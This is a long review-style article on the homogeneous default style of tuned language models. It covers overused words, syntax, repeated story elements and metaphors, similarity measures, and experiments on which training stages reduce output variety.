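More training can change a model's style in ways that a few examples can't. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a collection of tweets greatly reduced the gap between models and people in Biber's features. Before fine-tuning, a detector could identify nearly every tweet that a model wrote from only a topic. The unusual style is therefore a default that training can change, at least when there is plenty of text in the desired genre.

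### Overused words

Readers usually notice vocabulary before grammar. In the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. People use these words mostly in fiction, where they don't stand out, but GPT-4o used them in every genre.

The best-known overused word is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts, including "delves" and "underscores". These words were far rarer in the kinds of text that models probably learn from, such as Wikipedia, news and older abstracts. In small samples, Juzek and Ward found no variety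 of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against the popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own English.

That left post-training as the main suspected cause. In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete the same abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned model, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more than the human authors did.

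This comparison shows that the habit arises after the base stage. To find out whether raters' tastes cause it, Juzek and Ward recruited people from countries where companies often hire raters, including some in Africa and Asia. The participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings. In pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, the figure was only 46.6 per cent.

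Juzek and Ward call the overall preference highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent. In fact, the same people rated many pairs, and all the ratings concerned just 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives an average preference of 0.524 with a test statistic of 33.2, but that statistic measures the distance from zero, and the relevant comparison is with an even split of 0.5. The two figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce. Strong optimisation pressure can turn a slight preference into a pronounced tendency, so the explanation is plausible, but this experiment gives it weak support.

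A larger comparison covers six families of models. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, devised a score for how much of a word's overuse appears after the base stage. Let H, B and I be the shares of human, base-model and tuned-model passages that contain the word. The score is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

If "crucial" appeared in 5 per cent of human passages, 7 per cent of the base model's and 16 per cent of the tuned model's, the score would be 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07. The second term subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all scored high. The score's name refers to preference tuning, but the tuned models had also gone through instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

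Many of the words at the top of the list, such as "research" and "study", are ordinary in scientific writing, and Juzek and colleagues infer that the models exaggerate what is already typical. Such exaggeration is closer to choosing the most common answer than to averaging. When the researchers counted all words, including "the" and "to", the tuned version was nearer to human usage than the base version in five of the six families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the tuned version had a smaller advantage in two families and was further from human usage than the base version in the other four. The overall improvement therefore seems to come mainly from small words such as "the" and "to".

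### A denser style in recent models

Models' habits of grammar and style change from one generation to the next. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examined conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used rare word pairs more often than people do, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for things that living beings do, as in "the deadline ate the weekend". Most also strung more nouns together in conversation, as in "funeral flower delivery schedule".

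The human texts in this comparison were only roughly similar to the models'. The conversational ones were film subtitles, which are unusually simple. The researchers therefore also compared each of the models' sentences with a plainer one that had the same meaning, which they made by translating the original into Japanese and back. This removed most of the rare word pairs. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the output of the older Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model much less. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and larger still for the version trained to reason.

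Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code, where a program rather than a reader judges the answer, rewards short and dense wording. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length. The model then used shorter constructions even where that made its language less human, and the effect extended to constructions that had not come up in the training. This shows that pressure for brevity can produce a dense style, but not that it did so in the commercial models. If the explanation is right, part of the current default voice does not come from pooling people's tastes. The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on features linked to difficult reading.

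### A mean, a narrow band or a point outside

The best evidence that language models write in an averaged style comes from Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. They used a detailed computer grammar of English to count the constructions in opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and in paragraphs that six models wrote from the same headlines. The 12 journalists with the most text in the sample differed more from one another than from a model. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that this makes sense if the models' text is "averaged".

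Both an average writer and a writer some distance from the average would produce this pattern. Suppose that each journalist is at a distance of 1 from the average journalist, each in an unrelated direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, any two journalists are about 1.41 apart. A model exactly at the average is 1 from each of them. A model 0.9 from the average, in yet another unrelated direction, is about 1.35 from each, which is still closer than the journalists are to one another. Other results in the same study suggest that the models were away from the average. Their syntax formed a tight cluster, separate from the combined text of the *Times* journalists and from the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia. All six models were from 2023 and had no instruction tuning, so these results don't establish what an assistant's default voice is like.

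Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the exercise with newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and with *Times* articles from 2025. The journalists' range of constructions had hardly changed. The tuned models had a narrower range than both the journalists and the older models. They also wrote fewer short sentences. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer (counting punctuation marks as words), compared with 1 to 4 per cent of the tuned models' sentences. Some of this may be due to the task. The tuned models, unlike the older ones, were told to write a paragraph of two or three sentences, and because they were given only a headline, they seem to have avoided names and dates that they would have had to invent. But Nieth and colleagues, with different prompts, also found less variety than in human writing in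 four of their five registers, though they found more in conversation.

Rallapalli and colleagues found that, within each genre, human texts tended to fall in the middle and model texts around them, which is almost the opposite of an averaged voice. The result is rough because it reduces 67 features to two dimensions and includes some very old models. It is still consistent with tuned models each departing from human habits in their own way while sharing a few tendencies.

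The evidence suggests that tuned models write within a narrow range centred some distance from the human average. On most single features, this range overlaps with what some people write, but its combination of features and its use of words such as "tapestry" go beyond what people write in the same genre. Essays that people have a model edit can also fall outside the human range, as a later section describes. "Average" is a better description of the older base models. A person with typical writing habits would therefore not get typical text from a tuned model, though they might still like it, since people often enjoy reading things they would never write.

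## Stories and open-ended answers

Counts of grammar and vocabulary don't measure what a text is about. A story about a shipwreck and a story about a divorce can use participles at the same rate. People who complain that a chatbot tells everyone the same story usually mean its plot, characters and images as well as its sentences. Studies of model-written fiction have examined how good a single story is and how much the stories resemble one another, and people often treat evidence on the first question as evidence on the second.

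### How good is one story?

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with professional authors. The researchers took 12 *New Yorker* stories and had GPT-4 summarize each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of about the original's length from each summary, which made 48 stories including the originals. Eight creative-writing experts proposed criteria, which the researchers turned into 14 yes/no tests. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers, applied the tests. Three of them read each story, without knowing who had written it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" verdicts for four of the tests and the average for all 14.

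| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative ending | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| World building and setting | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 94.4 |
| Character development | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| Originality in form | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 |

*New Yorker* stories are a demanding comparison. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) scores human stories on a scale from plainer to more literary style, and the *New Yorker* stories are about two standard deviations away from stories in two other collections. The models of 2023 fell far short of some very polished fiction, but how they compared with an ordinary person is unknown because Chakrabarty and colleagues included no amateur writers.

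The pass rates also don't measure whether the models' stories were alike. Each model wrote only one story per plot, and the plots came from the *New Yorker*, so the models had little chance to repeat themselves. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites the result in a review that calls AI-generated literature "both shallow and narrow", but the result is evidence only that it is shallow.

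The study's evidence of sameness comes from a few experts' remarks about how they had recognised the models' stories. One found "inky sky" and "etched" in story after story. Another listed "tendrils", "inky darkness" and sentences built like "In the days that followed, X became a legend because Y." A third began to read the stories as if the same writer had written them. These are recollections from a few people who had read about 11 model stories each on average, but they fit later counts of overused words such as "tapestry".

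Chakrabarty and colleagues also studied writers who used a model as a co-author. Those writers complained of repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and moralistic, predictable endings, according to *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in stories by eight models were more stylised than human-written characters, more likely to change during the story, and more often symbolic, which the paper interprets as a sign of a lesson in the background. Whether a single story should end with a moral is a matter of taste, so such endings are a sign of sameness only if nearly every story has one.

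The 2023 pass rates don't describe current models. In a newer comparison, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what the passage should contain. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts blind, though never their own. They preferred the human one in 82.7 per cent of pairs. (Fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works reversed this preference, as a later section describes.)

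The 131 members of the public who judged the same material consistently preferred the models' writing. They tended to give reasons such as flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. So even the quality of a 300-word excerpt depends on who is reading it. The three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several stronger generations, so the experts' verdict may be out of date.

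### Measuring likeness with embeddings

To measure sameness, researchers ask a model for many replies to one prompt and compare them. Reading every pair is slow, because 50 replies make 1,225 pairs. Most studies therefore use an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

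similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

Real embeddings contain too many numbers to check by hand, and a single number has no obvious meaning. In this invented example, the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and each reply gets three numbers with obvious meanings.

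| Reply | Being a metaphor about time | Water | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Time is a river that carries every boat to the same sea. | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B: Time runs past us like a quiet stream. | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C: Time is a thief who takes one coin a day. | 3 | 0 | 2 |

For A and B, the products add up to 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11, and the lengths are √13 and √10, so the similarity is 0.96. B and C score 0.79, and A and C score 0.69. The average is just over 0.8, even though one of the three replies has a different idea from the others. Every score is high because the replies share a topic and a form.

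### Repetition within and between models

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 real user requests to GPT-4 that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

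The researchers averaged the similarity among the 50 replies each model gave to each request, and the average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Replies from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some also shared wording. When asked to advertise a set of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Qwen gave exactly the same motto for a page about success, which is less surprising because they come from the same company.

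How striking these numbers are depends on what they are compared with. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a reference for the scale. As the example above suggests, two replies to the same request will score far higher whatever they contain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison. From the replies of 43 of the original models, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8.

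An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about the same as that between replies with different ideas, so the high figures for overlap between models are much weaker evidence of repetition. Some repetition remains, however. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Fifteen newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did no better, with an average similarity of 0.805 within one model.

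Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 identify what each reply compared time to, a method that does not use embeddings. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors from the newer models and 90.2 per cent of 2,150 replies from the original 43 models. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the original models' replies. As in the opinion surveys, the models mostly gave the modal answer, and other answers were rare.

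People might do no better on this task, since comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Time was also the topic, out of 12, on which each model's replies were most alike, so it is a favourable example for the argument that models repeat themselves.

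When the prompt asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea appeared in about 35 per cent of the replies that had an identifiable idea, down from 48 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Plots that are close to everyone's

Fiction allows a comparison with human writing that the metaphors lack, because people on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts have been writing stories to shared prompts for years. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) chose 44 prompts and, for each, two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so it was unlikely that one author had copied from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote two stories per prompt.

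The researchers showed a judge one story and two candidates, and asked which candidate's narrative was closer to the first story's. When only one candidate has the same source as the first story, the judge should pick it about half the time, unless stories from that source are unusually alike or unusually different. When the first story was by one of the larger models, the judge picked the story by the same model in 80 to 90 per cent of comparisons for most of those models. When the first story was by a person, the judge picked the other human story in only 30.8 per cent of comparisons and a model's story in the remaining 69.2 per cent.

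Automated judges made these comparisons, and GPT-5 did at least part of the judging in most of them. Human annotators judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the main automated method 82 per cent of the time. Their verdicts also show that different models' plots resemble one another more than they resemble human plots. When the first story came from one model and the candidates from a different model and a person, the annotators chose the model's story in 91.1 per cent of their verdicts.

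The contrast looks larger than it otherwise might because the two human stories came from different people, while each model was compared with itself. A single person who answered the same prompt twice might also write two similar stories. But this is the right comparison for a question about millions of people using the same few models, since those models take the place of many different authors.

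The results for human stories depended on the models they were compared with. In a test with only the four leading models, counting only the judge's fully confident verdicts, a human story was closer to another human story than to a model's 6.8 per cent of the time. In a test with three small Olmo 3 models, the figure was 50 per cent. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models have converged on a "mean" narrative, which is close to any one person's story but lacks the range of many people's.

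This is some of the best evidence for an averaged voice in current models, whereas the evidence on grammar placed tuned models at some distance from the human average. But "mean" may be the wrong word, because a story about a shipwreck and a story about a divorce have no midpoint in the way that lengths of 40 and 200 words do. A model that always developed a prompt in the most predictable way would also be fairly close to everyone, and this test can't be used to distinguish that from averaging.

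Simple remedies had little effect. D K and Hatzel gave each model all the stories that it and the other models had already written and asked for one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much more like one another's than like human ones. Raising the temperature helped a model that had only been instruction-tuned, but made little difference to two later versions that had also been preference-tuned.

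Models still have distinct voices. A story was usually more similar to another by the same model than to one by a different model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories, and found that the strongest current models can name the laboratory behind a text from a single sample, though they have more trouble with open models. An attentive reader can tell the voices apart, but they vary less than the voices of the same number of people would.

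### Elara, Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five prompts to sample 20,000 stories from four current models. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. Hamilton and Mimno trace these words to preference data, which is discussed in a later section.

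A larger study covers 20 models and four languages. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories from sets of five pictures or words that each story had to include. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the number of all named characters, the chance is

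(sum of c × (c − 1) over all names) / (N × (N − 1))

If four characters out of ten are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 0.13. Under an ordinary prompt, the models averaged 0.073. A model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters, even when told to avoid clichéd names.

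Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in the models' stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the top five names in each language with the top five in official records and found no overlap except in French, where Leo led both lists. Even there, 16.6 per cent of the models' characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7 per cent of births. Hamilton and Mimno found that the words they studied are also uncommon in published literature and in the text that base models learn from. Averaging human choices, or taking the majority choice, would not produce so many characters called Elara. Like the use of "tapestry", these names are a habit outside the human range, even if the plots are close to what many people write.

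The researchers also tried to get rid of the repetition. When they banned each model's 20 most frequent names, it began repeating others. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, called 44 characters Hemlock. The share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52 to 20 per cent, because the models began to invent names. A more elaborate method worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names, and a program then chose a set whose names had rarely come up in earlier stories. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.004, but it requires a record of the other stories, which a chatbot answering one person doesn't normally have.

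### A good story that everyone gets

In a small blind test, three readers compared some of the stories with varied names to ordinary ones and showed no significant preference for either. This is what one would expect, because someone who reads a single story about Elara has no reason to object to her name, while an editor who receives 50 of them does. Variety can only be judged across many replies, so a model's replies can become more varied without becoming individually better, or better without becoming more varied.

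Ordinary readers often rate individual model stories well. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found stories by people and by models largely indistinguishable in quality. The only significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the models. Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues tested 1,682 readers (*Beijing News*, 新京报, 2026) with three human stories and an AI version of each. Readers were poor at telling them apart and seemed fairly happy with the AI versions (Marketplace, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?*, 2026).

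Readers can like a story and still notice that it is formulaic. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), GPT-4o wrote new stories from the premises of ten winning entries in a flash-fiction competition. Readers who did not know the source judged GPT-4o's stories kitschy (roughly, cheap and sentimental), even when they liked them better than the winners.

These comparisons tend to hide how alike AI stories are, because in several of them the models worked from human ideas. Weisberg's AI stories were versions of human ones, GPT-4o worked from the premises of competition winners, and the models in both of Chakrabarty's studies received a plot or an outline. D K and Hatzel found models to be most alike in the part that these studies took from people. A model that writes well from 12 human plots might have used the same setting, such as a lighthouse, for several of the stories if it had invented the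 plots itself.

Average ratings, like the Borda count, can favour the all-purpose condolence note. Suppose Anna, Tomasz and Mei each give it 7 out of 10, while each special note gets 9 from the person it suits and 4 from the other two. The all-purpose note wins, because each special note averages only about 5.7. But if a model sometimes wrote each of the special notes, all three people could find one they rate at 9 by asking for a few drafts. They can't do that if the model writes much the same all-purpose note every time, because they would rate each new draft at about 7 too.

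## Training experiments on where variety is lost

Base models give more varied survey answers than tuned models and use fewer stock words, so post-training seems the likely cause of the narrow default voice. Some researchers think it is. Others think that a base model already prefers certain answers, and that post-training only exposes this preference by teaching the model to answer requests. Better post-training data should fix the problem if post-training creates it, but if the preference comes from the base model, developers are working against habits learned in pretraining.

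Early work blamed RLHF. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among a model's summaries of one text and across its summaries of different texts, but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Later researchers could examine individual stages of training because some developers now publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each one.

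### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in three lines that share a base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its training starts with instruction tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. The Instruct line answers directly and goes through the same three stages, but its instruction-tuning examples come from a wider range of sources. The six models in the RL-Zero line go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

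The researchers gave each model 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They collected 16 replies to each prompt and measured variety as one minus the average cosine similarity between the replies. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62 | −38 |
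| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The two lines lost variety at different stages but ended up with about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. All the Think examples came from two models that produce similar text, so instruction tuning left little variety for preference tuning to remove.

The two lines are harder to compare than the table suggests, because the Instruct line's instruction tuning started from the Think line's instruction-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62 per cent of its variety, and training on the broader data restored 24 points. The experiment therefore shows that instruction tuning can raise variety as well as lower it, but not how much variety the broader data would have removed from the base model.

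The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average. Their training had no reward for good stories and left the stories about as good as the base model's, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. It could narrow the replies a great deal where the reward did apply, as on school mathematics problems, where it reduced the Instruct line's variety by 37 points.

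Any comparison between a base model and its first tuned version has a further weakness, because the prompt format changes along with the training. *Narrative Flattening* notes this problem in its own story experiments. The later stages all use the same kind of prompt, but their results still vary. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how hard each new reply is for a language model to predict from the earlier ones, and found that variety in Olmo 2 7B fell at every stage, including the last.

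### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct replies a set contains. A set of 16 stories can score from 1, if all are identical, to 16, if all are unrelated. Two replies with a cosine similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 replies. The base model's 16 stories scored 6.9 on average, compared with 2.6 for those from the finished Think and Instruct models.

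GPT-4.1-mini also rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. In the Instruct line, most of the loss of variety and most of the gain in quality came with instruction tuning, which took the score to 3.2 and the win rate to 93.1 per cent. The later stages reduced variety further and raised the win rate by about four percentage points. But because every story was compared with a base model's, the win rate had little room left to rise, so the later stages may have improved quality more than this suggests.

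A measure of distinct phrases moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.23 for the base model's stories to about 0.80 for the finished models'. They used more varied wording for more similar content, which is one reason two studies of diversity can disagree without either being wrong.

Some loss of variety is welcome. Given a request for a condolence note, a base model might write 16 continuations that include a prayer, a funny story, a recipe and an advertisement for a funeral home. Tuning that removed only the recipe and the advertisement would make the replies less varied without leaving any user worse off, but if it also removed the prayer, Tomasz would be worse off. The average similarity doesn't distinguish these cases because it counts every difference equally.

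On six tasks where a program can check the answer, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 replies and then among the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, variety among all replies fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.318. Among working programs it fell from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop of 0.032. About nine tenths of the loss therefore came from the disappearance of programs that did not work.

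On other tasks, more of the loss was real narrowing. The estimated share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent on IFEval, which asks for text that meets conditions such as a set format. IFEval is the closest of the six to ordinary writing, so its figure is the most relevant to the default voice. The share for stories and opinions is unknown, because no program can mark them as correct. On the questions about contested values, both lines kept only 22 per cent of the base model's variety.

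The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this restored no variety on any task and conclude that the training itself had removed it. Their figures support this for stories and value questions, but not for summaries. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors.

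### Rivers and sandwiches

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) makes the main case that the preference is already present in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used an image that models tend to choose for those topics. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of these five topics. It had a clear favourite image for four of them: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The training had taught the model what a metaphor should look like but had not supplied these images.

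Next, they added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again from the start. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of replies, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not pick up food metaphors at all, such as one comparing time to a sandwich, even after 14 passes through its training data. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its replies.

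Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their follow-up contradicts the strong form of this claim, because the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it among the roughly 1,000 training examples. They tested only metaphors for time, on one small model. A more cautious reading is that tuning needs very few examples to bring out an image the base model already favours, and several times as many to teach it a strange one.

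The researchers also looked for the preference in base models. After the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's base model produced a wide range of images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it completed the metaphor with a river 87 per cent of the time. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of cases. A base model can therefore be as repetitive as a tuned one if the prompt makes it write like an assistant.

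But other prompts made the base models' replies varied again. When the prompt gave three well-worn metaphors as examples, 99 per cent of the replies used a river or a thief, but with three less conventional examples only 29 per cent did, and the rest used 26 other images. The base version of Olmo 3 also compared time to a thief more often than to a river, whereas the tuned versions use a river in all the samples that Fortier and colleagues print. Post-training seems to have changed which image was most common, as well as making the model answer like an assistant.

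Part of a recent base model's existing preference may come from text written by earlier chatbots, not only from human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its original training text contained more assistant-like examples.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, offer an account that fits both sets of results. They asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, using 100 different lead-ins that ranged from playful to formal. A base model's most frequent digit changed with the lead-in. After instruction tuning, every lead-in produced nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one particular lead-in. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then mostly made the most likely choices even more likely.

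On this account, a base model has many possible voices, some quite narrow, and instruction tuning makes one of them the default however the user phrases the request. The evidence is weaker for writing than for digits. Samanta and colleagues picked the best match from 100 candidates after seeing the tuned model's answers, which makes a match easier to find. They could not identify a match for random colour names or metaphors about time.

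### Habits that seem to come from tuning

Some habits are hard to find in base models. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that models assign to each number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version was further from an even spread. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its probability almost evenly, while the tuned version put practically all of it on 17.

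Tuning strengthened one existing pattern and, in Ansari's view, introduced another. Base models already tended to avoid the first and last numbers in the range, and tuning made them avoid these almost completely. Base models chose multiples of ten (other than those at the ends of the range) about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models chose them at no more than 12 per cent of that rate.

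However, each base model was tested with only one style of prompt, and Samanta and colleagues found that the numbers a base model produces most often depend heavily on the prompt. A different prompt might have brought out the tendency to avoid round numbers. This problem affects the whole dispute, because nobody can try every prompt, and a habit that seems absent from a base model may appear under an untested one. The claim that a habit was "already there" is also hard to refute, because some prompt can get a base model to write almost anything.

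In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. The models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked for any word. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had figures from American students, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'.

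Parikh then put the same questions to checkpoints of open models. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After instruction tuning, the model picked it in 27 of 198 attempts, more often than any other word. It became rarer again after later training stages. Only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples contain the word, but some of them include a simulated tool for picking random words that returned "serendipity" more than any other word. These examples are a plausible source of the model's preference, though Parikh did not test this by retraining the model without them.

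Most of the other answers look more like existing preferences that tuning exposed. Parikh took the six or so most popular answers in each category and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. In 56 to 68 per cent of categories, it was the answer that the 105 models gave most often, compared with 17 per cent by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, instruction tuning did not raise that share, but it raised the proportion of replies that gave the most common answer from 23 to 54 per cent, partly because the base model often failed to give a proper answer.

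The lighthouse stories are harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, one of their four story-writing models, for the 11 recurring words. Of the 78,958 stories in the data, 3,053 (under 4 per cent) contained at least one, compared with nearly nine in ten of the models' own stories. The number of lighthouse stories must be lower still, because the 11 words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor".

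The words were more common in the data for later stages, appearing in 3.0 per cent of the instruction-tuning stories, 8.0 per cent of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9 per cent of the stories for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the later stages are the source of the pattern, but a model that only copied the data would still write far fewer such stories than trained models do. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill much of the remaining data, and so towards the harmless stories that are left.

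This can be reconciled with the sandwich experiment, in which a single odd example had no effect but seven copies were enough. The 3,053 stories are many more than seven, although they are spread through a much larger collection. Hamilton and Mimno counted words and did not train any models, so finding the cause would take two further tests: prompting Olmo 3's base model like an assistant to see whether Elias already appears, and retraining it without the 3,053 stories.

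### Models that vary too much

Tuned models do not always vary too little. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small tuned models with people by asking how likely two independent replies to the same prompt are to match. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three answers, the chance that two of them agree is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If a model splits its answers 90, 10 and 0 per cent, the chance that two of its answers match is 0.82. The ratio of this chance to the one for people is about 2.2, which is above 1 because the model varies less than people do. A ratio below 1 means that the model varies more, which the researchers call over-dispersion.

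On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then trained all four on real respondents' answers. A small amount of this data could raise the ratio, as it did for Qwen3.5 2B, which had started closest to the human level of 1 but rose to 2.2 on one survey before it fell again. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10 per cent of 1.

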